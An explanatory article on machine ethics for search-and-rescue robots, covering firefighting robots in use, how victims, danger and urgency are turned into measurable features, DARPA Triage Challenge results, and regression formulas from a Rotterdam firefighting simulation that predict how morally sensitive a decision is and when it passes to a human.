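# Machine ethics in search-and-rescue robots: modelling moral sensitivity to victims and danger

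## Rescue robots, the moral choices they meet, and what moral sensitivity means

A search-and-rescue robot is a ground, air or water robot that people use to find, reach or help others after a disaster or in a fire. Machine ethics is the attempt to build moral considerations into how a machine decides. Rescues can involve such considerations. For example, a robot searching a burning office building may find a badly injured person when the temperature inside is above the limit that firefighters treat as safe. An officer outside, the robot's operator or, in principle, the robot must then decide whether to send a firefighter in.

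The case comes from *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025), which used a computer simulation based on the work of the Rotterdam fire brigade and its firefighting robot. Victims and fires were icons on a grid of 14 offices, and a counter showed the estimated number of minutes the building would stand. When the heat was above the limit, a firefighter could still enter safely if the robot had already put out at least one of the large fires. Otherwise the firefighter turned back without the victim, though a real crew might not be able to turn back in time.

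### What rescue robots do today

Rotterdam's firefighters send explore-and-extinguish robots into buildings too dangerous for people (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024, *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*). The robots carry thermal and ordinary cameras, a laser scanner for mapping, sensors for temperature and explosion danger, a fire hose, and a water shield to protect the robot. Firefighters use the sensor data to locate the source of the fire, choose between extinguishing and evacuating, and judge whether colleagues can follow. Verhagen and colleagues describe firefighting robots in general as "mostly teleoperated", meaning a person steers them from a distance.

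The Dutch national fire service's drone and robot team supported crews at 330 incidents in 2023, according to Security Management's *Drones en robots van Team Digitale Verkenning afgelopen jaar 330 in actie*. That figure includes both flying drones and ground robots. At a fire in the village of Rutten, crews from three regions, including Rotterdam's, sent in two robots named Brutus and Fikthor. Camera images showed the crews where to aim the water, while an indoor drone checked whether the structure was sound enough for people to enter. In *The next step*, the team's manager, Heinecke (2024), lists searching for victims among the uses of such a robot. Heinecke also notes that the robot weighs 400 kg and that no rescuer should be near it when it works indoors, and states on one of the closing slides that unmanned systems do not replace rescuers.

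Newer robots can do more kinds of tasks, but people still mostly control them. Singapore's civil defence force is testing a remotely operated robot that can move a burning electric car up to 300 metres and spray it with water mist (Mohamed Yusof, 2026, *SCDF trials new robotic firefighter to handle EV fires*). South Korea's National Fire Agency received four unmanned vehicles from Hyundai for remote firefighting and search, according to eWeek's *Hyundai's Robot Firefighters Head to South Korea* (2026). Rocking Robots' *Hyundai unveils unmanned firefighting robot for high risk fire scenes* reports that, according to Hyundai, the model was first put to real use at a factory fire. Zoria (2026) reports in *Ukraine's new 1.3-ton robot firefighter shoots water up to 50 meters* that a new 1.3-ton Ukrainian machine can carry wounded people out of danger as well as spray water 50 metres. Deventer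 RTV's *Brandweer IJsselland zet nieuwe onderwaterdrone in voor zoekacties* describes a remote-controlled underwater vehicle with cameras and sonar that a Dutch brigade uses to search for missing people. Autonomous operation is mostly still planned. The Wolf R1, another firefighting robot, is "fully remote-controlled" according to A+A's *The future of autonomous firefighting*, but its developers are working on software that would let it recognise obstacles and steer around them.

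Fire services value these robots chiefly for keeping crews out of places they might not survive, which the Los Angeles department sees as their greatest benefit, according to Firehouse's *Firefighting Robots* (2026). However, a Dutch project summarised by Holland High Tech found that human scouts are still faster in straightforward situations, and that the robot is worth using in confusing, high-risk ones. Many firefighters are also sceptical of new technology. They rely on intuition and teamwork, which a badly integrated robot may disrupt, according to a commentary summarised in Universiteit Leiden's *Firefighting robots must be developed responsibly* (2025).

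As long as a person steers a rescue robot, that person makes the moral choices, and the robot only needs to be safe and reliable. This is likely to change. Verhagen and colleagues note a strong preference in rescue robotics for robots that do more on their own, because steering one through smoke takes up an operator's attention. But a robot that plans its own search also decides, in effect, which victims wait longer for help.

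### The choices that recur

The robots in the 2025 simulation always went to the nearest office they had not yet explored. This rule saves travelling time, but it also determines whom the robots look for first, whether or not anyone describes it as a moral rule. A person in the far corner has to wait, even if they have little time left.

Crews must also choose between rescuing people and fighting the fire. The simulated robots began with an offensive deployment, going in to find and bring out victims, and the question of whether to switch to a defensive deployment aimed at the flames came up four times in each task. A robot faced a smaller version of this choice whenever it found a mildly injured person in a burning office. Neither order was reliably safe, because iron sometimes fell from the roof and blocked the exit if the robot extinguished the fire first, and the fire sometimes spread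 if it evacuated the person first.

Rescuers must also weigh the risk to themselves against the risk to victims. The opening case is the plainest example. Sending firefighters in to locate the source of the fire is a harder one, because it endangers particular people for the sake of whoever is inside, and there may be no one.

The simulation left out a robot's choice of whether to leave an assigned task to help someone else. For example, a robot on its way to check a stairwell where a family may be trapped might pass an injured man. If it stops, the crew will wait longer for news of the stairwell and may act on the belief that the robot is already there. If it goes on, it leaves behind a person it has found to look for people who may not be there.

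### Machine ethics and two ways of judging an act

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveys 49 papers describing 48 machines with some ethics in their programming. Such a machine is usually called an artificial moral agent, meaning a robot or program designed to take moral considerations into account when it acts. The name implies more than it should. Some philosophers reserve moral agency for beings that choose freely, deliberate about what they ought to do and understand moral rules, and Tolmeijer and colleagues avoided the term for similar reasons. Using it here does not imply that the robot is responsible or conscious.

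The philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents, described in the survey, helps to classify rescue robots. An aircraft's autopilot is an implicit ethical agent because its designers made it safe but put no moral premises in its program. An explicit ethical agent uses moral knowledge or reasoning to make decisions. Remote-controlled firefighting robots are implicit agents. A robot that calculated how much was morally at stake in entering a room, and acted on the result, would be an explicit ethical agent, though still a long way from a human one.

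Designers can give a machine its moral premises from the top down by writing rules, such as one that the robot never asks for a firefighter when the heat is above a set limit. They can also work from the bottom up by fitting a model to people's judgements about many cases. Hybrid systems combine the two methods, for example by letting a model learn from people's judgements within limits the designers have fixed.

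Whichever method they use, the designers need a view of what makes an act right. Wiedemann and Marchesi (2025) contrast consequentialist reasoning, which judges an act by its results, with deontological reasoning, which judges it by rules or duties. Utilitarianism, a form of consequentialism, holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. In deontological reasoning, an act can be wrong even when its results would be better.

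Utilitarian and duty-based reasoning can disagree about the injured person in the office building, as some invented figures show. Suppose that sending a firefighter raises the victim's chance of survival from 10 to 60 per cent, but carries a 20 per cent chance that the firefighter dies. The expected gain is 0.5 lives and the expected loss is 0.2, so a utilitarian who counted only expected lives would send the firefighter. A rule against ordering anyone into heat above the limit forbids this, and would still forbid it if the victim's chance of survival rose to 90 per cent. Such a rule is a hard constraint, meaning that it excludes an action whatever its benefits. But there is also a duty to help a person in mortal danger, so a duty-based robot would need some way of ranking the two duties.

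### Two meanings of moral sensitivity

In psychology, moral sensitivity is something a person has. The psychologist James Rest treated it as one of four components of moral behaviour, which Garcia, Bridges and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Value-Focused Discussions on Scientists' Ethical Decision Making*, describe as follows:

- moral sensitivity, the ability to identify the morally important features of a situation and how a decision might affect others;
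- moral reasoning (Rest's own term was moral judgement), the capacity to work out which action is right;
- moral motivation, the intention to do it, which means putting moral values ahead of competing ones;
- moral implementation, actually carrying it out in spite of obstacles such as weakness of will or lack of time.

These processes interact rather than follow a fixed order, and a person may be good at one and poor at another. Garcia and colleagues saw such a gap when they brought 14 science professors together for ten discussions over a year. The professors became better at recognising the ethical side of a scenario, but their moral reasoning did not improve.

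Battistuzzi, Grassi and Sgorbissa (2024), in *Exploring the ethical sensitivity of Ph.D. students in robotics*, had 21 doctoral students read an online story about a drone engineer at an earthquake site and asked them whether particular scenes raised an ethical concern. In one scene, a corporate sponsor pressures the engineer to show off a drone on real missions although it still has battery problems. Twenty students saw an ethical problem and named the risk of using an immature machine, but only four noticed the sponsor's role. In another scene, the engineer has forgotten some generators and thinks of borrowing one from the firefighters. Only five students reached this scene, and two of them saw something wrong. The sample is small and the method qualitative, so the counts are weak evidence about roboticists in general. They do illustrate that moral sensitivity as an ability involves noticing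 both that a situation raises a moral question and which facts make it do so, and that people who manage the first can miss much of the second.

Machine ethics adopted this sense of the term. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, whose scheme Tolmeijer and colleagues report, rate artificial moral agents by how autonomous they are and how sensitive they are to moral considerations. An agent can rate high on one measure and low on the other. A robot that explores a building alone, nearest room first, has a good deal of autonomy and almost no sensitivity to moral facts. A device that warned an operator of a moral problem but could not move would have much more moral sensitivity than autonomy.

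Moral sensitivity can also be a property of the situation. Verhagen and colleagues call a situation morally sensitive when what someone does in it can affect another's welfare, rights or values, directly or indirectly. In this sense, a situation's moral sensitivity is how strongly a decision in it affects people's welfare, rights or values, as rated by people or predicted by a model. It is low for checking an empty storeroom and high for the decision about the injured person in the heat.

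Robotics papers tend to start by treating moral sensitivity as an ability of the robot and end by treating it as a property of the situation, as the work on Rotterdam's robot shows. The 2024 paper requires that the robot be "sufficiently able to identify morally sensitive situations", which is close to Rest's first component. Engineers who build such an ability need something to check it against, so the paper classifies an operator's interventions as hits, misses or false alarms according to whether the situation really was morally sensitive. This presupposes that each situation has a correct answer. The paper proposes to predict that answer from moral features, which are measurable facts such as the number of victims or the risk of collapse. By 2025 the answer was a number on a seven-point scale. Survey participants rated described situations, and the simulated robots used formulas fitted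 to those ratings to predict how morally sensitive a new situation was.

This is a reasonable way to make an abstract requirement testable, but in the 2025 study people did most of the noticing, in Rest's sense, because expert firefighters said which facts matter before any robot moved. If a victim shouts that there is a child in the next room, and the formula has no term for what victims shout, the score does not change. A robot can predict people's ratings accurately and still miss a fact that any bystander would find decisive.

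### A score and its two jobs

The simplest way to turn several moral features into one number is a weighted sum: multiply each feature by a fixed number, its weight, and add the results. Take a robot that scores rooms by the number of victims, with a weight of 3, and by danger on a scale from 0 to 5, with a weight of −1. A room with two victims and a danger of 4 then scores

(3 × 2) + (−1 × 4) = 2.

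A room with one victim and no danger scores 3, so the robot goes there first. The weights, invented for this example, contain a moral judgement. They set an exchange rate between features, which here means that one more victim makes up for three more points of danger.

In this example, the robot compares its options and takes the one with the highest total score. The 2025 simulation instead uses the predicted ratings to determine who decides. When the score for a situation is above a set level, called the allocation threshold, the robot passes the decision to a human; below that level, it decides for itself. The aim is to combine the robot's independence with meaningful human control, so that its behaviour responds to human reasons and people who understand it remain responsible for it.

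A fact such as danger can count in opposite directions in the two jobs. It lowers a score that ranks destinations, because it is a reason for the robot to stay away from a room. But danger is also a reason to involve a person, so it raises a score that measures how much is morally at stake. With the sign of the danger weight reversed, the room with two victims scores 10 and the safer room still scores 3. If the allocation threshold is 5, a human decides about the first room and the robot about the second. The score of 10 indicates that the decision is grave, but not whether to enter the room.

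## Turning victims, danger and urgency into features a robot can measure

The earlier example gave numbers for the victims and danger in each of the two rooms, but no robot has a sensor for either. Robots have cameras, microphones, radar and thermometers, and their designers have to connect what these instruments measure with what matters morally.

For a victim, the chain starts from a moral concept, a person who needs help. No instrument can measure need from a distance, so designers choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it, such as a warm, person-shaped patch in an infrared image. A thermal camera supplies a reading, which is a grid of temperatures. Software turns the grid into an uncertain estimate, such as a probability of 0.6 that someone is lying behind a desk. The program then stores a coded value, perhaps 1 for "victim", and the moral score uses only that value.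 Someone who sees the 1 cannot tell whether it came from a clear view of a waving man or from a warm radiator.

### Finding victims

Each sensor detects a different sign of a living person. A thermal camera works in the dark but loses contrast when the surroundings are as warm as a body. Colour video shows shape and posture but needs light. A microphone works only if the person makes a sound. Radar can detect the small chest movements of breathing.

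Robots that look for casualties usually combine several kinds of sensing. Hughes, Hussing and colleagues describe one such system in *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (2025). A drone flies over the site, using one detector for colour images by day and another for infrared images by night. Wheeled robots then drive to each person, stop, and record ten to fifteen seconds of video or radar to estimate pulse and breathing. They also play spoken instructions and record the answers.

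The drone passes over the same people many times, so its software treats any new detection within 2 metres of a known casualty as the same person. This helps avoid repeat counts, but the software can still count two people lying a metre apart as one, or somebody who crawls 3 metres between passes as two. The number of victims therefore depends partly on the distance chosen, even though it looks like the most objective moral feature.

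Detectors attach a confidence score to each detection, usually between 0 and 1, and designers choose how high it must be before the detection counts. A lower cut-off misses fewer people but produces more false alarms. A missed person may die, and so may a firefighter sent into an empty burning room by a false alarm. The simulated four-legged robot in *Situation Aware Frontier Prioritization for Quadruped Search and Rescue* (2026) confirms a victim only after repeated evidence, but uses tentative detections to help decide where to explore next. This is sensible because a second look involves much less effort and risk than a rescue attempt.

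A detector's confidence score of 0.6 can be read as a probability of 0.6 only if about 60 per cent of the detections with that score turn out to be people. A detector that meets this condition in a car park may fail to meet it in a smoky office.

### What a probability of 0.6 does to a count

To see how such a probability can arise, suppose a robot checks 100 rooms, 20 of which hold one person each. It detects 15 of the 20 people and raises a false alarm in 10 of the 80 empty rooms.

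| | Person inside | Nobody inside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector reports a person | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Detector reports nobody | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The detector finds 75 per cent of the people, but only 15 of the 25 rooms where it reports someone contain a person. The expected number of victims in such a room is therefore 15/25, or 0.6. In a room where it reports nobody, the expected number is 5/75, or about 0.07. A program that codes rooms with no reported person as 0 leaves a quarter of the people out of the score.

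The correction can change where the robot goes. In the earlier example, the dangerous room with two victims scored 2 and the safe room with one victim scored 3. If the probability that the safe room contains a victim is 0.6, its score falls to 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and the robot goes to the dangerous room first.

The expected number of victims does not show how the possibilities are spread. Suppose the robot reports five people in a hall, each with probability 0.6, so the expected number is 5 × 0.6 = 3. If the five detections are independent, the chance that the hall is empty is 0.4 to the fifth power, or about 1 per cent. But all five may depend on one fact, such as whether a row of warm shapes is a group of people or a bank of heaters. Then the hall holds five people with probability 0.6 and none with probability 0.4. The expected number is 3 in both cases, but an officer deciding whether to send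 in a crew would want to know whether the chance of an empty hall is 1 per cent or 40 per cent.

### Judging injuries from a distance

A count treats all victims alike, but rescuers sort them by injury, a process called triage. The largest recent public test of whether robots can help with triage is the Triage Challenge, a competition run by the US military research agency DARPA. Its events in 2024, 2025 and 2026 used mock disasters, so even the outdoor results do not come from real rescues.

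The most detailed figures come from Team Chiron, which finished fourth of 11 teams in 2024. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2026) reports two of its runs, with 20 casualties played by volunteers and medical manikins. The robots had to report nine findings for each casualty, including severe bleeding, wounds in four body regions and whether the eyes were open. The team compared the detectors' raw output with that of a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities in which one finding changes the estimates of others. For example, an amputated leg makes severe bleeding very likely even if no camera has detected blood.

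Of 180 possible findings, the detectors alone attempted 55 and got 25 right. With the network, the system attempted 171 and got 96 right. The share of all possible findings it got right rose from 14 to 53 per cent, but accuracy on attempted findings rose only from 46 to 56 per cent, so most of the gain came from answering more often. On severe bleeding, the most urgent item, the full system was right for 12 of the 19 casualties it found, a result that coin tosses would match or beat nearly one time in five.

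The 2025 event was harder, with darkness, smoke and some casualties under a shallow layer of rubble. Each team's total combined its scores from two scenarios, a crashed aircraft and a night ambush. DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* gives the winning team, DART, 536 points for the aircraft and 192 for the ambush. Coordinated Robotics, third overall, had the best night score with 279. The University of Maryland's *UMD’s Team RoboScout Delivers Again* reports that RoboScout found the most casualties. It still finished second, so finding people and judging their injuries are evidently separate abilities.

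These totals also depend on how the organisers weighted errors. According to DARPA's *Systems Competition* page for 2025, a correct answer on severe bleeding earned 4 points and a wrong one lost 2. A coin toss gained (0.5 × 4) − (0.5 × 2) = 1 point on average, so a team with no information did better by guessing than by leaving the field blank. This is harmless in a competition, but a guess that looks like a finding can mislead if a robot's estimates feed a decision about who gets help.

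DARPA changed this in its rules for the finals, held in Texas in November 2026. Both wrong and missing answers lowered the injury score, and each false alarm lowered the search score. Teams first took separate tests in finding casualties, rapid assessment, injuries and vital signs, and then worked alongside human medics. In the final scenario, a tornado had struck an open-air market, leaving 54 casualties, some in collapsed buildings and basements (Violante, 2026, *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*). RoboScout won with custom-built drones and three four-legged Spot robots.

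DARPA awarded that prize for the most lives saved, as scored in the exercise, when robots and medics worked together. DART came second, although it had won three of the four separate tests. More accurate measurements do not guarantee a better rescue, since someone still has to act on them in time. The rankings also don't measure how often a robot would miss someone in a real fire. The 2025 event excluded fire and extreme temperatures, while the finals included smoke and fire.

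### Danger, and to whom

Danger is harder to code than the presence of a victim, because several physical quantities contribute to it and each affects people and machines differently. Falling masonry threatens victims, firefighters and robots. Carbon monoxide can kill an unprotected victim within minutes, but a firefighter with breathing apparatus can work in it for a while, and it does not poison a robot.

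A moral score needs separate measures of danger to the victim, to rescuers and to the robot, because no single weight would be right for all three. Danger to the victim is a reason to hurry, while danger to a rescuer is a reason to stay out. Danger to the robot matters mainly through its effects on people, since a wrecked robot cannot search the next room and may block the corridor.

Temperature and gas sensors give direct readings, but often only for the place where the robot stands. The four-legged robot in *Seeing the Invisible* (2026) carries a radiation detector with this limit, so a low reading in the doorway doesn't show how much radiation there is in the far corner. No comparable instrument measures structural state, so robots and officers have to infer it from cracks, sagging or the progress of the fire. A clock can measure fire duration, another moral feature that Verhagen and colleagues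 suggested, but half an hour of fire weakens a timber floor far more than a concrete one.

*PA-SaR* (Dimša, Grouev and colleagues, 2026), a simulation study from Delft, shows how designers can turn such hazards into codes. It divides a disaster site into a grid and stores several values for each cell. Robots see the cells within a fixed range unless a wall blocks their view.

| Feature of a cell | True values | Error when a robot sees the cell |
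|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 0 = passable, 1 = blocked | none |
| Victim | 0 = absent, 1 = present | none |
| Fire | 0 = safe, 1 = flammable, 2 = burning, 3 = burnt | none |
| Terrain risk | safe, moderate or high, on a scale from 0 to 1 | random error within a fixed bound |

The numbers in the fire codes are labels and don't measure severity. If a designer multiplied them by a weight of −1, burnt ground would count as worse than burning ground. In PA-SaR, the controller that learns by trial and error avoids this by receiving a separate yes-or-no input for each of the four fire states.

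The simulation also treats danger to the robot separately from danger to the victim. The robots' planners exclude burning cells but allow burnt ones, whereas simulated victims rank both as the least safe. A robot is more likely to slip into a neighbouring cell when terrain risk is high. But the victim code records nothing about injuries, and a robot that sees a cell always knows whether it contains a victim. Missed and false detections lost teams points in the DARPA events. PA-SaR has no such errors within a robot's view, so its results cannot show how well the method would handle them.

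### Urgency

Urgency depends on at least two time limits, one for the building and one for the person. For a burning building, the usual measure is its resistance to collapse, the estimated number of minutes it will stand. The 2025 simulation of Rotterdam's robot supplied this number as a counter, but at a real fire somebody has to estimate it. For a bleeding patient, EMS1's *Inside the $73M race to build synthetic blood for the battlefield* (2026) gives 36 minutes as the time available to save a life. This is only a rough guide, because a severed artery leaves much less time than a slow bleed.

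A robot that considers only one time limit, such as how long a building will stand, can choose wrongly. In an invented example, one victim has 15 minutes to live in a building that will stand for 40, and a second victim is stable in a building that will stand for 25. Each rescue takes 10 minutes. A robot that ranks victims by how soon their buildings will collapse would rescue the second victim first. But the first victim's rescue must begin within 15 − 10 = 5 minutes and the second's within 25 − 10 = 15, so the robot should start with the first victim to save both.

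Deadlines also simplify how chances of survival fall over time. Suppose that a ten-minute delay lowers one victim's chance of survival from 80 to 50 per cent and another's from 30 to 25. The second victim is in a worse state, but the first loses six times as many percentage points. A feature that measures how badly victims are hurt would therefore rank these two in the opposite order to one that measures how much they lose by waiting.

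Medical triage categories reflect both how urgently people need treatment and whether it is likely to help them. They commonly separate people who need treatment at once from those who can wait, those with minor injuries, and those whom the available treatment is unlikely to save. People in the last group may have the least time left and still not be treated first. Because a triage category is already a judgement about priority, a robot that combines it with survival time in a score may count the same fact twice.

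### Where the measurements mislead

A proxy can miss part of what it stands for even when the sensor works perfectly. A thermal camera used to measure how dangerous a corridor is to walk through records the temperature of visible surfaces, not of the air between them. *Understanding Fire Through Thermal Radiation Fields for Mobile Robots* (2026) partly addresses this. A Spot robot combined thermal and depth images into a three-dimensional map of hot surfaces, then used the physics of radiation to estimate the heat reaching the space around them. This gives a better estimate of radiant heat, but smoke and hot gas along the ceiling are separate hazards.

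Designers must also decide what value to give a fact the robot does not know. In PA-SaR, every cell starts at 0 on each feature, so an unseen room is recorded as passable, free of fire and empty of victims. Dimša and colleagues call this an optimistic starting point, but assuming there is no fire endangers the robot, and assuming there are no victims is pessimistic about finding anyone. They therefore store a separate confidence value for each cell, which also starts at 0, rises when a robot looks at the cell and falls when it looks elsewhere. In the version where distance matters, and with the best possible scan quality, one look from a third of the sensing range raises confidence to 0.61 and a second raises it to 0.85. A single look from the edge of the range raises it only to 0.01. The confidence value helps only if the program that ranks the rooms uses it.

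No data existed for calculating how often one injury accompanies another, so Team Chiron turned doctors' phrases into probabilities, setting strong causal links between 0.8 and 0.95 and moderate ones between 0.4 and 0.6. The robots' detectors produced no findings about head injuries, but the full system inferred an answer for 19 casualties and was right about 15. Those answers are useful to a medic who knows where they came from, but in a moral score an inferred "no head wound" looks the same as an observed one. DARPA's report form had a third option, "not testable", which shows that information is missing but provides no number for a weighted sum.

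Cut-offs create sharp differences where the facts change gradually. The 2025 rules gave 3 bonus points for locating a casualty within 5 minutes, 2 points up to 10 minutes and 1 point up to 15. A robot that missed the five-minute mark by two seconds lost a point, but scored the same as one that took almost ten minutes. The drone system in *ATRACT* (2026) sorts casualties into low, mild and severe injury, so two nearly identical patients can fall into different categories. Medics have good reason to use categories, which are quick to read under pressure, but a robot given only the category cannot tell a borderline case from a clear one.

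Detection errors affect some casualties more than others. In an invented example, 90 of 100 casualties lie in the open and 10 lie under rubble, and a robot finds 87 of the first group and 3 of the second. Its detection rate is 90 per cent, but it misses seven of the ten people who cannot free themselves. Fully hidden casualties are hard enough to find that DARPA (2026) left them for the last stage of its plan. Some methods for seeing into rubble are at an early stage. *From Rubble Simulation to Active Magnetic Mapping* (2026), for example, tested magnetic mapping on simulated collapses.

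A microphone also cannot find an unconscious person who makes no sound, and a conscious person who is deaf or does not understand the robot's language may seem unresponsive. Small children fill fewer pixels in a drone's image. Hughes and colleagues merge detections within 2 metres of each other, so a child in a parent's arms could be counted with the parent as one person. The team adapted its daytime detector using only pictures from its own drone, so it is less certain that the detector will find people unlike those in the pictures. One of the team's methods for reading a pulse selects skin by a range of colours, and if that range is too narrow, the method will fail more often on some skin tones or on skin covered in soot.

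These errors bias any search that ranks rooms by the number of victims detected, because help goes first to those who are easiest to detect. Giving victims a higher weight does not correct the bias, since a person the robot has missed still counts as zero.

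## Predicting moral sensitivity from people's ratings

A robot that has measured the victims, the heat and the time left must still estimate how morally sensitive a decision is. For the 2025 simulation of Rotterdam's firefighting robot, Verhagen and colleagues based this estimate on a survey in which 54 people rated the moral sensitivity of a handful of fire situations. They then fitted formulas that predict such ratings from a few moral features.

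### What the raters saw

Verhagen and colleagues worked with the Rotterdam fire brigade and asked expert firefighters which features of the situation mattered most in each of four decisions. They settled on four features per decision, always including how long the fire had been burning. The survey then described each decision in two versions.

| Decision | Values that differed between versions | Value that stayed the same |
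|---|---|---|
| Keep searching for victims, or switch to containing the fire | people inside: 0 or unclear; fire duration: 15 or 30 minutes; time to collapse: 60 or 90 minutes | fire source unknown |
| Extinguish first, or evacuate first | people inside: 1 or 3; smoke spreading normally or fast; fire duration: 30 or 45 minutes; fire source known or unknown | none |
| Send in firefighters to locate the fire source | people inside: 0 or unclear; time to collapse: 60 or 90 minutes; temperature below or close to the limit | fire duration 15 minutes |
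| Send in a firefighter to rescue a victim | distance from victim to fire source: small or large; fire duration: 30 or 45 minutes; temperature below or above the limit | time to collapse 30 minutes |

The temperature limit in the survey was the point at which materials in the building catch fire by themselves. The descriptions also mentioned firefighting guidelines. For the second decision, raters read that crews normally extinguish first, but may have to evacuate first when the fire source is unknown and smoke is spreading fast.

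Raters scored each case from 0 (not morally sensitive) to 6 (extremely morally sensitive). They then altered the cases. For example, someone who had rated a case below 2 could say which changes to its features would have raised the rating above 4. Finally, raters said how comfortable they would be if the robot made the decision, and their answers later helped to set the allocation threshold.

The survey yielded 1,153 data points, about 21 per person. If all 54 people rated all eight cases, they gave only 432 direct ratings. Verhagen and colleagues do not break down the total, but some of the rest must have come from the altered cases, because the formulas cover values that the described cases never included. For example, no described case involved slowly spreading smoke or a search for the fire source in heat above the limit.

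Verhagen and colleagues do not describe the 54 raters. They describe the 72 people who later worked with the simulated robots, nearly all of them under 35 and most with a university degree, but a TU Delft project summary lists the survey and that experiment as separate studies. In *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, a doctoral dissertation that includes this work, Verhagen (2026) acknowledges that its studies relied mainly on laypeople, so the raters probably had no firefighting experience. The formulas can only reproduce the views of the people who answered. Firefighters who have sent colleagues into a burning building might rate that decision quite differently from people who have only read about it.

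### Fitting a formula to ratings

Linear regression finds the weighted sum that comes closest to a set of known answers. Suppose three people rate a rescue decision with 30, 60 and 90 minutes left before the building collapses, and give it 5, 3 and 2. No straight line passes through all three points. The regression chooses the line for which the squared errors add up to the smallest total, which here is

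rating = 6.33 − (0.05 × minutes to collapse).

The line predicts 4.83, 3.33 and 1.83, each within a third of a point of the actual rating. The intercept, 6.33, is the prediction when every feature is zero. The coefficient, or weight, is −0.05, so each extra minute lowers the predicted rating by 0.05, and ten extra minutes lower it by half a point.

These weights come from data, unlike the invented ones in the earlier example. They reflect the raters' moral judgements, though the raters probably didn't know which exchange rates would result.

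Some features are categories, not quantities. A program cannot multiply "unknown" by a weight, so it gives every category except one a variable that equals 1 when the category applies and 0 when it does not. The remaining category is the reference. If "no victims" is the reference and "one victim" has a coefficient of 4.63, then a situation with one victim scores 4.63 points higher than the same situation with none. Choosing a different reference changes the coefficients but not the predictions.

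Verhagen and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each decision and dropped fire duration from all four because it was not statistically significant. They could not distinguish its effect from zero using the ratings, but it may still be morally relevant, and the firefighters had thought it important enough to name. Duration also overlaps with time to collapse, since a building that has burned for longer usually has less time left, and the effects of two correlated features are hard to separate in a regression.

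### The four formulas

In the formulas below, M is the predicted moral sensitivity. The minutes to collapse and the number of victims are entered as actual numbers, and every other input is either 1 or 0.

For the choice between continuing the search and switching to a defensive deployment, the reference is a building with no victims and a known fire source:

M = 0.37 + (3.74 × victims unknown) + (4.63 × one victim) + (4.65 × several victims) + (0.002 × minutes to collapse) + (0.39 × fire source unknown)

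With 90 minutes to collapse and the fire source known, the time term adds 0.002 × 90 = 0.18, and the predictions depend only on the victims:

| Victims | Calculation | Predicted moral sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 + 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Unknown | 0.37 + 3.74 + 0.18 | 4.29 |
| One | 0.37 + 4.63 + 0.18 | 5.18 |
| Several | 0.37 + 4.65 + 0.18 | 5.20 |

For the choice between extinguishing and evacuating first, the reference is fast-spreading smoke and a known fire source:

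M = 2.20 + (0.31 × number of victims) − (0.41 × normal smoke) − (2.22 × slow smoke) + (1.73 × fire source unknown)

A situation with one victim and fast smoke scores 2.51 if the robot knows where the fire started and 4.24 if it does not. If the smoke is slow and the robot knows the source, the score is 0.29.

For sending in firefighters to locate the fire source, the reference is a building with no victims and a temperature close to the limit:

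M = 3.58 + (2.27 × victims unclear) + (3.76 × one victim) + (3.26 × several victims) − (0.020 × minutes to collapse) − (0.61 × temperature above limit) − (1.48 × temperature below limit)

In the simulation, this decision came up once per task, with 120 minutes left and the temperature near the limit. The formula gives 3.58 + 2.27 − 2.40 = 3.45 if it was unclear how many people were inside, and 4.44 if several were known to be inside.

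For sending in a firefighter to rescue a critically injured victim, the reference is a temperature above the limit and a large distance between the victim and the fire source:

M = 6.47 − (0.050 × minutes to collapse) − (1.91 × temperature below limit) − (0.48 × small distance)

With 30 minutes to collapse, a temperature above the limit and a large distance, the predicted score is 6.47 − 1.50 = 4.97, which indicates a highly sensitive decision. This case resembles the introductory example of an injured person in a hot office building. If the temperature were below the limit, the score would fall to 3.06.

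### What the coefficients show

Several results are what most people would expect. Whether anyone is inside matters far more than anything else in the choice of deployment. Sending firefighters in is more sensitive when there is less time before collapse, and a rescue is more sensitive when the heat is above the limit. The formulas are plausible as a rough guide to when people think something serious is at stake.

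Other results are harder to accept. In the deployment formula, going from no victims to one adds 4.63 points, but going from one to several adds only 0.02, so a building with ten people trapped scores almost the same as a building with one. In the formula for locating the fire source, several victims score half a point less than one. Giving the building 25 more minutes to stand lowers the moral sensitivity by the same amount.

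The formula for extinguishing or evacuating counts victims individually but gives each one little weight. Not knowing where the fire source is adds 1.73 points, as much as five or six extra victims. In a Delft bachelor's thesis, *Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent*, Pandeva (2024) tried many combinations of inputs in an earlier version of the four formulas and found a similar pattern. With one victim and fast smoke, the score was always below the allocation threshold when the fire source was known and always above it when the source was unknown.

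For the decision to locate the fire source, sensitivity is highest when the temperature is close to the limit. It is 0.61 points lower when the temperature is above the limit and 1.48 points lower when it is below. The score therefore seems to reflect more than how much could go wrong, since the hottest building should otherwise score highest. Similarly, in the rescue formula, sensitivity is 0.48 points lower when the victim is close to the fire source than when the victim is far away, although being close presumably puts both victim and rescuer in more danger.

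Time to collapse barely affects the moral sensitivity of the deployment decision. Its coefficient is 0.002, so the decision is 0.3 points more sensitive when the building will stand for 150 minutes than when it is about to fall. In the other formulas, the coefficient for time has the opposite sign.

Some predictions fall outside the rating scale. Pandeva lists 0 to 150 minutes as the possible range for time to collapse. At 150 minutes, with heat above the limit and a large distance, the rescue formula gives 6.47 − 7.50 = −1.03, but raters could not choose a number below 0. The formula for locating the fire source gives 6.14, above the top of the scale, for one victim, 60 minutes and a temperature close to the limit.

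A score of −1.03 could not occur in the 2025 simulation, where the heat passed the limit only in the last 50 minutes. But milder conditions can also produce negative scores. The rescue formula gives −0.44 with 100 minutes left, a temperature below the limit and a large distance. Verhagen and colleagues describe the predictions as running from zero to six, so the program may have replaced negative values with zero, though they do not mention doing so.

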